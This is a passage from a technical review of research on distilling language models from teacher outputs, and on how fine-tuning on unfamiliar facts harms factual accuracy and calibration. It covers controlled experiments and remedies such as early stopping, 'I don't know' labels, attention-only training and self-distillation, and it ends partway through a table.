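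The tokens that became more likely after training were mostly expressions such as "wait", "but" and "let". This resembles the Berkeley finding about style, yet the larger students had also become much better at mathematics. In reasoning traces, the form of the answer is partly the ability itself, because "wait" often comes just before the model checks its work, and a student that learns when to write it may also learn when to look for a mistake.

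### Choosing a teacher for general instructions

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, had twenty teacher models answer the same 100,000 ordinary requests, then fine-tuned five small base models, of 1.5 billion to about 4 billion parameters, on each teacher's answers. Larger teachers were often no better than medium-sized ones from the same family. For example, students of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 did better than students of the 405-billion-parameter version.

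The group compared GPT-4 with six open teachers on a second set of instructions, some of them written by humans. The student was always a 4-billion-parameter Llama model, and its score was the average percentage of comparisons it won on two tests. GPT-4's student scored lowest, at 5.7. The student taught by Google's Gemma 2 9B scored 14.9, and the one taught by Qwen2.5 72B scored 16.2.

GPT models assigned these scores, so they are open to the Berkeley group's criticism. Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 did badly as a teacher because its answers were shorter and the judge rated shorter answers lower. The ranking is evidence about which teacher produces the students that judges rate highest, and GPT-4's students may have been just as accurate as the others.

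Xu and colleagues' explanation is that some teachers are more compatible with a given student than others. They measure compatibility by the base model's average loss on the teacher's answers before fine-tuning, where a high loss means poor compatibility. Using this loss alongside a measure of answer quality improved their predictions of which teacher would work best. Students also tended to do better with teachers from their own model family. For example, Gemma 2 2B learned most from its own instruction-tuned version.

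Average loss only partly reflects knowledge mismatch, because one unknown date among hundreds of predictable words barely changes it. A developer could therefore choose a highly compatible teacher and still train the student on many facts it doesn't know.

### The dispute over distillation through an API

In June 2026 the programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the database Redis, called distillation through an API impossible. An API lets customers' programs send prompts to a company's model and receive its answers. Ryan Greenblatt, of the research organisation Redwood Research, and Nathan Lambert disagreed. Much of the dispute comes from two meanings of "distillation", which Lambert separates in *The distillation panic* (Interconnects, May 2026).

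In the older, technical meaning, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. If the teacher gives token v the probability p_T(v) and the student gives it p_S(v), training reduces

−Σᵥ p_T(v) log p_S(v).

In the everyday sense of distillation, the student trains on text the teacher wrote, and the loss for each token y is −log p_S(y). Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) points out that DeepSeek made its distilled models this way.

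On the technical meaning, Lambert agrees with Sanfilippo. He had written in February that APIs do not give customers the information this method needs. But training on text is possible, and the two methods are more closely related than the dispute suggests. If the teacher draws each token y at random from its own probabilities, the expected value of −log p_S(y) equals the sum above, so text is a noisy sample of the same information. Suppose a teacher assigns a probability of 0.6 to someone being born in March and 0.4 to May. A student given the probabilities can learn this split from one example. A student given only text would need about a hundred answers to the same question to estimate it with a typical error of five percentage points.

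In practice, developers collect one or a few answers to each prompt and often discard the worst, so the training data doesn't represent the teacher's full range of answers. The student therefore misses most of the information about the teacher's confidence, but it can still learn a method from a worked solution.

In Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* (2025), Greenblatt considered how to copy a powerful model's abilities into a weaker one without copying any harmful goals. He wrote that the student would need a possibly huge number of examples demonstrating the abilities the developers wanted to keep. His view allows for copying abilities through text, but it agrees with the Berkeley group's view that a student cannot be expected to acquire abilities the examples don't show.

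Lambert thinks copying helps less than many people who worry about it believe. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, written in the summer of 2026, he argues that a stronger model's answers are most useful when a developer enters a new field, such as research-level physics, and needs a first set of examples, which is followed by a lot of filtering and reinforcement learning. He adds that the strongest models are often hard to use as teachers and that a smaller, unexpected model often works best, which is consistent with Xu and colleagues' results. He believes copying has contributed less to final performance as reinforcement learning has grown.

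*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, a June 2026 essay, goes further. It argues that the large gains in reasoning come from reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts, and that copied traces merely provide a good start. Developers could do without the traces by having a model make many attempts and training it on the successful ones, though this would take more computing. OpenAI's comparison doesn't settle this. Exact traces kept their advantage after a small amount of reinforcement learning, but a long run might have reduced it.

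### The gap between open and closed models

The Berkeley group expected companies with much better base models to keep their lead over imitators. By December 2026 the lead was short. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. The first publicly available closed model to reach that level, Claude Fable 5.1, had done so 93 days earlier. The best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a lag of about four months from two other measures, one based on the length of tasks a model can complete.

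These figures do not show that imitation closed the gap, because Raschka compared finished models whose developers had also improved the pre-training and added large amounts of reinforcement learning. The Berkeley group measured how much imitation improved a fixed base model. The group recommended improving base models, so a strong open model is compatible with their conclusion.

The timing does little to support imitation as the main cause either. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when Meta released it in 2024, before reasoning traces became common training data. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64. If copying traces were steadily closing the gap, the lag should have fallen more clearly over those two years. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, so the true gap could be larger.

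Copying may still have helped. In February 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot of gathering more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude, according to Interconnects. Lambert estimates 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which would total 34 to 85 billion tokens, more than the whole SFT dataset for OLMo 3. Lambert thought this much data could meaningfully improve a model but doubted that it was crucial. Testing this would require training the same base model with and without the copied text, and Moonshot has published no such comparison.

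### Coverage, and why facts are the exception

The experiments disagree less than their titles suggest, because whether an ability transfers depends partly on how often the training examples use it. Almost every ChatGPT answer displays its tone, so any large sample teaches the tone, whereas a method for solving equations appears only in examples that use it. The Berkeley group's broad data came from whatever people had asked ChatGPT, and its student models did not improve at mathematics or programming. DeepSeek's student models, trained mostly on worked solutions in those two subjects, became good at both. They also started from better base models, so coverage was not the only difference.

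Teaching facts takes far more examples than teaching methods, because the teacher has to supply each fact separately. A student that memorised 10,000 people's birthdays could answer only 1% of questions covering the birthdays of a million people. Targeted imitation improved LLaMA's score on Natural Questions, but those questions concern Wikipedia subjects, many of which probably appeared in LLaMA's pre-training data.

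Longer reasoning is unlikely to supply knowledge the student lacks. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) considers two reasons why small reasoning models fail: they may be poor at noticing when a line of reasoning isn't working, or they may need information that internal reasoning cannot recover. Better traces could help with the first problem by showing a student when to change its approach. The clearest example of the second is an isolated fact, such as a stranger's date of birth.

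A teacher's text can add new facts if it states each one often enough, as in the continued pre-training that Becker and colleagues recommend. In ordinary imitation data, most facts appear once or twice, while every example has a confident tone. The 13B LLaMA model had ChatGPT's authoritative manner after training on 20 million tokens of this data, but after 150 million it still answered fewer factual questions correctly than before fine-tuning.

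## Whether training on unknown facts makes models less accurate

Schulman, Gao and Goldberg argued from first principles that training on unfamiliar facts would make a model less truthful. In 2024, Gekhman and colleagues tested part of this claim and found that a model that learns new facts in fine-tuning gets worse at questions it could already answer. How much worse depends heavily on how long the training lasts and which facts it includes.

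### The controlled experiment

Gekhman and colleagues took their facts from Wikidata, a public database that records each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as Paris, location and France. They used EntityQuestions, a dataset that turns these records into short questions and answers. Their training questions covered 12 relations, including birthplaces, spouses and capital cities, and they reserved 7 others for a separate test. They fine-tuned the base version of PaLM 2-S, the middle of five sizes.

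To grade the facts they used SliCK, their repeated-questioning test. The table gives its exact rules and the share of facts in each grade.

| Grade | Ten most probable answers | 160 random draws | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | All correct | Any result | 24% |
| Maybe known | Some correct | Any result | 23% |
| Weakly known | None correct | At least one correct | 17% |
| Unknown | None correct | None correct | 36% |

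Every training set had 6,142 questions in the same mix of relations, and only the share of unknown facts changed. No subject or answer appeared in both the training and test questions, so a model could not learn a test answer during training. When one fine-tuned model scored lower than another, it was almost always because it failed on facts the base model had known. The researchers call these failures hallucinations, whether the model has lost the fact or still has it but doesn't produce it.

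Each model trained for 50 passes through the training data, by which time it could reproduce every training answer. The researchers also noted the pass at which it scored best on a separate set of questions, usually between the fifth and the tenth. Ending training at that point is called early stopping.

The models learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. At the best-scoring pass, they had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. The unknown facts had done almost no harm by then, since training on the known facts alone gave nearly the same score. After 50 passes, however, models trained on unknown facts were clearly worse than models trained only on the known part of the same data, and the gap grew with the share of unknown facts. Long training alone can't explain the damage, because the models trained only on known facts lost very little.

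### How much accuracy the model lost

Gekhman and colleagues summarised these results in an equation. Let K be the share of the training set that is known and that the model has learned, and U the share that is unknown and that it has learned. Then

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U,

where accuracy is the percentage of test questions answered correctly. The equation accounts for 86% of the variation in scores across training sets and passes.

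If half the training facts are unknown and the model learns only the known half, the equation gives 36.9 + 3.65, or about 40.6%. If the model learns everything, the predicted score falls by 4.15 points to 36.4%. The actual model scored 43.0% with early stopping and 38.8% after 50 passes, so the equation is about 2.4 points too low in both cases but predicts the size of the loss almost exactly. It is less accurate for a model that has learned only unknown facts, giving 28.6% when the real score was 25.8%. It also doesn't cover larger datasets, because K and U are shares of a fixed set.

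Accuracy also fell on questions about the seven relations that were not in the training data, though by less. For those questions the equation is 36.2 + 3.2K − 3.0U. Learning where unfamiliar places are located, for example, could make the model slightly worse at naming a company's founder.

### Why half-known facts made the best training data

The researchers also trained models on one grade of fact at a time. The table gives the percentage correct with early stopping, followed by the percentage after 50 passes. The natural mix has the same proportions of each grade as the full dataset.

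| Training facts | All questions | Highly known | Maybe known | Weakly known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 → 40.0 | 98.7 → 98.4 | 60.1 → 58.8 | 9.0 → 8.5 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 → 43.2 | 98.4 → 97.5 | 69.9 → 68.2 | 12.1 → 12.9 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 → 35.4 | 95.0 → 73.5 | 59.2 → 55.8 | 8.6 → 17.2 |
| Unknown | 37.5 → 25.8 | 95.6 → 55.8 | 52.9 → 36.6 | 6.5 → 12.2 |
| Natural mix | 43.5 → 41.8 | 98.0 → 95.5 | 67.6 → 61.7 | 14.1 → 14.8 |

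After 50 passes of training on unknown facts alone, the model did much worse even on the facts the base model had known best. It answered about 980 fewer of the 2,464 test questions on those facts correctly than it had with early stopping. With the natural mix, accuracy fell only 1.7 points between early stopping and the end of training, even though 36% of the facts in the mix were unknown.

Training on the maybe-known facts gave the best results. Compared with training on the best-known facts, it raised accuracy on other maybe-known questions by almost ten points and lowered accuracy on the best-known questions by only 0.3 points. The likely reason is that the base model already answers the best-known questions correctly whatever the prompt, so training on them has little to correct. The model also holds the maybe-known facts but produces them only with some prompts, and training on them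 probably teaches it to retrieve such facts more reliably.

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, found the same pattern after one training pass over 1,920 questions. Llama 3 8B's average accuracy, with five grades of test question weighted equally, was 57.5% after training on facts it had previously got right in a quarter to a half of attempts, 53.9% after training on the facts it knew best, and 45.5% after training on facts it had never got right.

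Even training on maybe-known facts can make a model less reliable on facts it knew well. Li, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual Learning*, trained two models on maybe-known facts alone and then graded every fact again. About 3% of the unknown facts for Qwen2 7B, and 8% for Llama 3 8B, had become maybe or highly known, although neither model had trained on them. But 21% of the highly known facts for Qwen2, and 14% for Llama 3, had dropped at least one grade. A highly known fact drops a grade if the model fails just one prompt out of ten, so some of the drops were chance, but retests of the untrained models suggested that many were real.

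### Three ways to limit the damage

Early stopping is the easiest remedy. Developers set some questions aside, test the model on them after each pass through the training data, and keep the version that scores best. This works in the experiment because the model learns the useful examples first. Gekhman and colleagues warn that it may work less well in training that covers many tasks, since each task may have a different best stopping point.

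Deleting the unknown facts removes that difficulty, and it barely reduced accuracy in their tests. They also tried keeping the questions about those facts and changing the answers to "I don't know". With early stopping and a training set in which half the facts were unknown, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Correct answers fell from 43% to 36% of all questions, but wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%. After 50 passes through the training set, the model was just as accurate on the questions it answered, so the new labels also seem to have prevented the damage from long training.

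### Facts that are obscure but not new

Early stopping may not be enough when the training facts are obscure. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) compared training on famous and obscure subjects in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*. In their most controlled test, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on questions about countries, sports and occupations whose correct answers were always "USA", "soccer" or "actor". One training set covered famous subjects, such as the actor Vanessa Angel, and the other covered obscure ones, such as the actor Edwin Wallock. The test questions all had other answers, so a model that had only learned to say "actor" would fail.

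The model scored 20.1% without fine-tuning, 44.5% after training on the famous subjects, and 37.4% after training on the obscure ones. Training on the obscure subjects therefore still helped, but less than training on the famous ones.

Ghosal and colleagues attribute the difference to which part of the question a model relies on. When it predicts Edwin Wallock's occupation, it can use his name or the word "occupation", which makes "actor" a reasonable guess for anyone. If the model only weakly links the name to the answer, training mostly strengthens its reliance on the question's wording. They prove that in a simplified one-layer network, this reduces attention to the name in every question of the same form. The network may then give a generic answer even when it still stores the right one. Training on famous subjects has the opposite effect. In Llama, training on obscure subjects also resulted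 in less attention to the names.

In a simulation, a small model saw every fact during pre-training and could recall them all. Fine-tuning it on the rarest facts still gave worse results than fine-tuning it on the most common ones, though the gap narrowed as pre-training went on. A yes-or-no test of whether the model knows a fact would not detect this effect.

On history questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the Llama model scored 61.4% after training on the more familiar half of the questions, 55.6% after the less familiar half and 58.8% after both. Adding the less familiar half lowered the score by 2.6 points, even though the researchers had tuned early stopping and other settings separately for each training set.

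### Which questions suffer most

An average over a whole test can hide a severe loss of accuracy on some of its questions. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. They used continued pre-training to teach a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model about 2,000 of these people, then used half of the 2,000 for fine-tuning and the other half for testing. The remaining 1,000 people were unknown to the model.

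In each experiment, the training data for one attribute used unknown people instead of known ones. Accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half on average. For birth years, it fell from 54.9% to 25.2%. Accuracy on the other three attributes fell by only about 3% of its original value, probably because the training data still included known examples of them. On real Wikidata questions of types the training did not cover, accuracy fell by about 18%.

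The distribution of the unknown facts mattered more than their number. When the training data for an attribute still included some known people, accuracy fell slowly at first as the researchers added unknown ones. When they removed the known people, even a few unknown ones severely reduced accuracy. A dataset with few unknown facts could therefore still do harm if they all concerned, for example, one branch of medicine. The main results also held for real facts from EntityQuestions, though the average loss of accuracy on the affected type was smaller, at 37%.

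Dang and colleagues also used tasks that combine a fact with reasoning, such as working out the tenth anniversary of a person's death. Training on that task with unknown people cut accuracy on it from 67.7% to 9.1%, but accuracy on adding up the digits of the death year fell only from 71.0% to 69.2%. Reasoning traces that mention unknown facts can therefore also reduce accuracy, although here the loss was mostly confined to the trained task.

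They found that training on unknown facts first and known facts last is a simple remedy. In the worst case they tested, where known facts made up 20% of the data, a model trained in this order did almost as well as one trained entirely on known facts, and better than one trained on the same data in random order.

### Unknown answers compared with false ones

The training answers in the studies so far were all correct, at least within the researchers' invented worlds. False answers have a different effect. In *Unveiling Imitation Learning*, Cho (2024) collected about 20,000 questions on science, common sense, reasoning and programming, most of them multiple-choice. ChatGPT wrote one explanation for the correct answer and another for a wrong one, so Cho could vary the share of false training answers. The table gives results for LLaMA 2 13B after five passes through the training data.

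| False training answers | Average over all tests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57.0% | 57.5% |
| 25% | 55.8% | 54.4% |
| 50% | 54.1% | 52.7% |
| 75% | 51.1% | 49.3% |
| 100% | 45.7% | 19.7% |

The model trained only on false answers scored below the 25% or so expected from random guessing on MMLU's four-option questions. It must have retained some information about the right answers to avoid them so often. For example, when asked whom to visit when sick, it chose an engineer over a doctor.

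The earlier averaging result helps explain why the collapse comes so late. Suppose a student knows the right answer to a four-option question, but a share f of its training answers are false, spread evenly over the three wrong options. The best imitator of those answers gives the right option a probability of 1 − f and each wrong option f/3. The right option stays the most probable until f reaches 75%. Above that, picking any one of the wrong options matches the training answers more often than picking the right one.

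The student doesn't learn this rule from unknown facts, because it has no correct answer to avoid. When Cho retrained the fully corrupted model on correct answers, most of its scores recovered substantially but not completely. In the published abstract, Cho calls the damage "verging on irreversible", which seems too strong given that result.

### Whether ordinary fine-tuning lasts long enough

Few developers train for 50 passes. Alpaca was trained for three and Tülu 3 for two, fewer than PaLM 2-S needed to reach its best score. If only the number of passes mattered, ordinary training would end before the unknown facts did much harm.

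Later experiments are less reassuring. Dang and colleagues found that accuracy on the affected attribute fell by about half whether they trained for 1, 3, 5 or 20 passes. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* repeated the original experiment with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, using equal numbers of highly known and unknown facts. Accuracy on other highly known facts peaked at 93% after one or two passes, then fell by about 15 points. Accuracy stayed stable when the training data contained no unknown facts. Each update changed the parameters more than in the original experiment's main runs, which may be why accuracy fell sooner.

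The number of passes is also a poor measure of how much a model changes. Gekhman and colleagues updated the model once for every 128 examples, so one pass took 48 updates and 50 passes took 2,400. At the same batch size, Tülu 3's two passes over 939,344 prompts would take about 14,700. But two passes train the model on each example only twice instead of 50 times, so it is less likely to learn a fact that appears only once in the data.

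In an experiment with continued pre-training, Dang and colleagues showed that the number of updates can greatly affect accuracy. With sixteen examples per update, a model trained on unknown birth years scored 56.0% on known ones, compared with 65.5% for a model trained only on known facts. With one example per update, and so sixteen times as many updates, the scores fell to 1.9% and 41.9%.

### Whether short questions tell us about instruction data

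Each answer in EntityQuestions is only a fact. Answers written for an assistant also contain explanations, connecting phrases and formatting, much of which the student can already predict. Unknown facts therefore make up a smaller part of what the student learns from, and probably reduce its accuracy less. Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that their results need testing on longer answers.

Accuracy also fell in the tests on longer answers, including the one in which Becker and colleagues varied the share of known claims. The 2026 replication found a loss with Alpaca's data too, though a smaller one. The direction of the effect is therefore well supported across several families of models, but developers can't use a score on short questions to predict how many errors a particular instruction dataset will cause.

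### What the accuracy tests leave out

These experiments measure how often a model fails on questions it could have answered. They provide much less evidence about the critics' main worry, that a model will guess when it has never known the answer. About a third of Gekhman and colleagues' test questions concerned unknown facts, and the models almost never got these right, so accuracy on them could hardly fall. Even the training sets made up entirely of known facts contained no examples of abstention, so comparing scores can't show whether unknown facts made a model more willing to guess.

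To measure that, researchers need a model that already declines some questions before fine-tuning. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) used Meta's assistant model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which refused 3,189 of their 21,036 questions, or 15%. They trained a small set of added parameters and left the original ones unchanged. After ten passes over ten unknown facts, the model refused none of the questions. It also began to repeat itself, giving the French town of Alençon as an answer more than 9,000 times across repeated tests.

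However, the refusals also disappeared when Pletenev and colleagues trained the assistant on one unknown fact and ten highly known ones. Every example in both sets gave a direct answer, so the direct answers may have done more than the unknown facts to stop the refusals.

Some of the overconfidence may also arise before fine-tuning. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on invented biographies. As soon as the models began to learn facts about particular people, they also began to make overconfident predictions about people absent from their training data.

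## Whether the cause is a habit of guessing or damage to stored facts

Researchers have proposed three explanations for the errors that follow training on unknown facts, and each makes a different prediction.

- **A habit of answering.** SFT rewards the model for answering every question, whatever it knows. Any unknown facts in the training data should therefore do similar harm, whatever they are about.
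- **Limited storage.** New facts push out old ones once the model is nearly full. The harm should be spread across everything it has stored, and should grow with the number of new facts.
- **Interference.** The model stores similar things in overlapping ways, so learning about one changes its answers about another. The harm should fall mainly on facts that resemble the new ones.

### How unfamiliar examples shape the errors

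Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, gave the habit explanation a more exact form. When a model has no knowledge about a training question, it can't easily link that question to its answer. It can still reduce its loss by learning what the answers to such questions usually look like. Kang and colleagues call the result a "blind guess". It is the single set of answer probabilities P that makes

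−Σ log P(yᵢ)

as small as possible, where the yᵢ are the training answers to all the unfamiliar questions. P ignores the question, so by the earlier averaging result it matches how often each answer occurs. Kang and colleagues expected a fine-tuned model to fall back on the same guess whenever a user asked about something unfamiliar.

They tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice exam. They counted a question as unfamiliar if the base model gave the correct letter a probability below about 70%. Half of the training questions were unfamiliar. In one training set, the answers to these questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the other, half were B and half were C. The answers to the familiar questions were spread evenly in both sets.

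Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached 25% for each letter, while the second model's approached 50% each for B and C, even when the correct answer was A or D.

A second test used TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, and counted a question as unfamiliar if more than six of the base model's twelve sampled answers were wrong. As the test questions became less familiar, a model trained on the true answer to every question gave more wrong answers, while a model trained on "I don't know" for the unfamiliar questions abstained more often. A third model, trained on the same number of "I don't know" answers but for random questions, abstained at about the same rate on familiar and unfamiliar ones. In the 2025 version of the paper, Kang and colleagues report the same pattern with a second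 base model, Mistral 7B.

The effect of the abstentions therefore depends on which questions they are attached to. This agrees with the experiment in which Becker and colleagues gave every model the same refusals but varied the share of known facts in the other answers.

The results show that unfamiliar examples control what kind of error a model makes, but they are weaker evidence that such examples cause more errors. On a balanced four-option test, a model is right 25% of the time whether it guesses evenly among the four letters or guesses only B or C. Training changed the number of false answers only when it let the model abstain instead. The definition of "unfamiliar" is also loose, since it includes questions the base model answers correctly five times out of twelve.

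### Whether the model still registers its own ignorance

If the problem is a habit, a fine-tuned model may still hold the information it needs to abstain. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which became much less likely to admit ignorance after fine-tuning on factual questions. They trained simple classifiers to tell from the model's internal activations whether a question was answerable or rested on a false premise. Classifiers trained on the original model still worked well on the fine-tuned one. The fine-tuned model's honesty score also recovered substantially after only 60 updates on examples that included refusals. They conclude that fine-tuning suppressed the expression of ignorance but left the underlying signal intact.

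The recovery is less impressive than it sounds, because this kind of retraining mostly made the model refuse more often. In the comparison of methods, it raised the score on false-premise questions from 56.5 to 68.6, but a model that refused everything would score 66.7 on an evenly balanced test. The gap between the refusal rates for unanswerable and answerable questions narrowed from 23.3 to 20.9 points. If the two kinds of question were equally common, refusals would have risen from 50% to 86% of the unanswerable questions and from 26% to 65% of the answerable ones.

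The classifiers are better evidence, but they also have a limit. A false premise often makes a question sound odd, and a classifier may detect that oddness, which an ordinary question about a stranger's birthday lacks.

### Why limited storage is an unlikely cause

*Physics of Language Models* (2024), by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, estimates from controlled experiments that a language model can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter. A model with seven billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates two to four bits per parameter, taking later work into account.

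By the lower figure, a 1.5-billion-parameter model can hold about three billion bits. Storing which of roughly 200 countries an invented town belongs to takes about eight bits, so a million such facts would take eight million bits, or 0.3% of the total, plus some for recognising the names. Even a full model would have to lose only a small part of its stored knowledge to make room. But capacity alone doesn't determine which facts training overwrites, so the question still needs an experiment.

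### A million invented towns

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, a 2026 replication of Gekhman and colleagues' work, Guy Kaplan and colleagues reproduced the loss, which was about 15 points on well-known facts. They then trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on invented facts instead of real facts the model didn't know, so that they could control how much the new subjects resembled real ones.

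The researchers invented two sets of facts, all answering the question "Which country is X located in?" In one set, X was a city-like name made by recombining pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena from Bergamo and Pasadena. In the other, X was a random identifier such as Loc_fcfb46ee. They assigned each name a real country and trained the model until it could reproduce every new fact.

After the model learned a million city-like names, its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points. With random identifiers, it fell by zero to four points, however many the model learned. The results changed little when Kaplan and colleagues replaced the real countries used as answers with invented ones or random labels. Accuracy still fell by 38 to 41 points with a million city-like names and by about four with a million identifiers.

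They also made intermediate kinds of names by replacing one or two pieces of each city-like name with pieces of identifiers. The table gives the results for 10,000 new facts. Similarity is measured between the internal representations of the new names and those of real cities before fine-tuning, and 1 means the representations point in the same direction.

| New names | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on real places |
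|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| City-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| City-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The model lost more knowledge when the new names more closely resembled real cities. This is strong evidence for interference rather than a simple shortage of storage, which should have made identifiers harmful too.

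Kaplan and colleagues argue that the results also count against the habit explanation, because both sets contained the same number of unknown facts. This inference is weaker, since they tested only questions that the base model had answered reliably, and a habit of guessing need not harm those answers. A model might also learn to guess about identifiers without extending the habit to ordinary names. Similarity could determine how far a habit spreads as well as which facts are damaged.

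Similar wording can spread the errors too. Dang and colleagues trained a model on reasoning tasks about unknown people and tested it on variants of those tasks. Accuracy fell by 16.6% on variants with similar wording but a different meaning, and by only 6.7% on variants with the same meaning but different wording. The model paid less attention to the person's name and more to the rest of the question, much as Ghosal and colleagues had found. Penalizing changes to the attention layers' outputs reduced the damage, which suggests that the change in attention caused part of it.

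The wording of the question can't be the whole explanation, because Kaplan and colleagues asked the same question about city-like names and identifiers. The invented people in Dang and colleagues' experiments all had ordinary-looking names, so the similarity of the names may have contributed there too.

### How learning about Bergadena can move Milan

Kaplan and colleagues explain interference by treating the model as an associative memory, a store that pairs each subject with its answer. When the model is asked which country Milan is in, its internal representation of Milan acts as a key to the store. The key produces a score for each country, and the model answers with the highest-scoring one, which should be Italy. Similar names have overlapping keys, so a change made for one name partly applies to the others.

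Suppose the model now learns that Bergadena is in Greece. The update raises Greece's score for Bergadena, and some of the increase leaks to Milan:

change in Greece's score for Milan = size of the update × overlap between Bergadena and Milan.

The size of the update depends on the learning rate and on how far the model was from answering "Greece" before the update. The overlap is the inner product of the two keys, which is large when they point the same way and zero when they are unrelated.

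In a made-up example, the model scores Italy 2 points above Greece for Milan, and the update would add 3 points to Greece if the two keys were identical. With an overlap of 0.7, Greece gains 2.1 points, so the model places Milan in Greece. An identifier with an overlap of 0.1 would add only 0.3 points, and the model would still place Milan in Italy.

In practice, one fact rarely has so large an effect. Thousands of new facts push towards different countries, and their effects on Milan partly cancel. The remaining disturbance grows roughly with the square root of the product of the number of new facts and their average squared overlap with Milan. The model loses a fact when this disturbance exceeds the correct answer's lead, so facts with a small lead should be lost most often. The replication with real facts fits this prediction, as accuracy fell by about 21 points, from 64% to 43%, on facts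 graded maybe-known and by about 13 points on those graded highly known.

Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that the theory is better at ranking cases than at predicting amounts, and even the ranking can be wrong. If the similarities in the table are the overlaps, a million identifiers should do more damage than 10,000 city-like names, because there are a hundred times as many of them and their squared overlap is only about 2.5 times smaller. But they did less than half as much damage. The measured similarities may include something that all names share, in which case the identifiers' true overlap with cities is much lower.

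The derivation also assumes the keys stay fixed during training. Kaplan and colleagues found the representations of real places moved by about 11% when the model learned city-like names and by 5% when it learned identifiers. This supports interference as a general explanation, but it also means the equation describes only part of the interference.

### Training only the attention layers

If new facts damage old ones, developers can protect the old ones by preventing the model from storing anything new. Language models have attention layers, which carry information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and hold much of the model's factual knowledge. Zucchet and colleagues found in their small models that training on facts about new people quickly corrupted the associations stored in the feed-forward layers.

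Kaplan and colleagues therefore trained some parts of the model and froze the rest. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly after training on equal numbers of known and unknown facts, except in the last row.

| Parts trained | New facts | Known facts outside the training data |
|---|---|---|
| All layers | 94.6 | 78.0 |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1 | 78.2 |
| Attention layers only | 1.0 | 93.1 |
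| All layers, known facts only | – | 95.8 |

Training only the attention layers taught the model to answer in the required form. The model learned almost none of the new facts and kept nearly all the old ones. This suits a developer who wants the teacher model's style but doesn't need its facts.

Attention layers do not themselves protect old facts, though. Whichever part of the model Kaplan and colleagues trained, accuracy on old facts fell as the model learned more new ones. In two larger models, with seven and eight billion parameters, training all the attention layers still taught the models enough new facts to reduce that accuracy. They avoided this only by training a single component of those layers.

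### Staying close to an earlier copy

Other developers want the new facts as well. For them, Kaplan and colleagues recommend self-distillation, which penalises the model for moving away from the output probabilities of an earlier copy of itself. They first trained the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learned the format, and froze a copy. They then continued on the full mixture with the loss

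L = L_SFT + λ · KL(p_earlier ‖ p_current).

L_SFT is the usual loss on the training answers. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the current model gives every token the same probability as the earlier copy did, and grows as their probabilities diverge. The number λ sets the strength of this penalty, and Kaplan and colleagues set it to 1. They also rescaled the probabilities with a temperature, which the following example leaves out.

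Suppose the earlier copy, asked about Bergadena, gave Italy a probability of 30% and Greece 2%. Ordinary SFT pushes Greece towards 100% and every other country towards zero. With λ = 1, the combined loss is smallest halfway between that target and the earlier probabilities, which puts Greece at 51% and Italy at 15%. Greece is now the top answer, so the model has learned the fact, but its scores have changed much less than under ordinary SFT, which also means less change to its answer about Milan.

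Self-distillation preserved 90.8% accuracy on known facts outside the training data, compared with 78.0% for standard SFT, and the model still learned 93.4% of the new facts. The best of four methods that limited changes to the parameters preserved only 83.4%. The associative-memory account predicts this difference, because limiting the overall size of an update does not target the old facts that overlap with it, whereas self-distillation acts directly on the competing answers.

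A further test supports this reading. Kaplan and colleagues applied the penalty to only 76 tokens at each position. The method worked as well as before when these were the tokens to which the earlier copy assigned the highest probability, but it gave no protection when they were chosen at random.

### The test on Alpaca's data

Lists of isolated facts don't represent instruction data well, so Kaplan and colleagues also trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca. They had a larger model pick out the examples that contained facts and turn those facts into short questions, then used SliCK to find the facts the base model knew well. To measure answer quality, they had a model compare answers to 200 AlpacaEval instructions with reference answers.

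| Training | AlpacaEval: answers preferred | Known facts after five passes | Drop from peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 38.8% | 82.0% | – |
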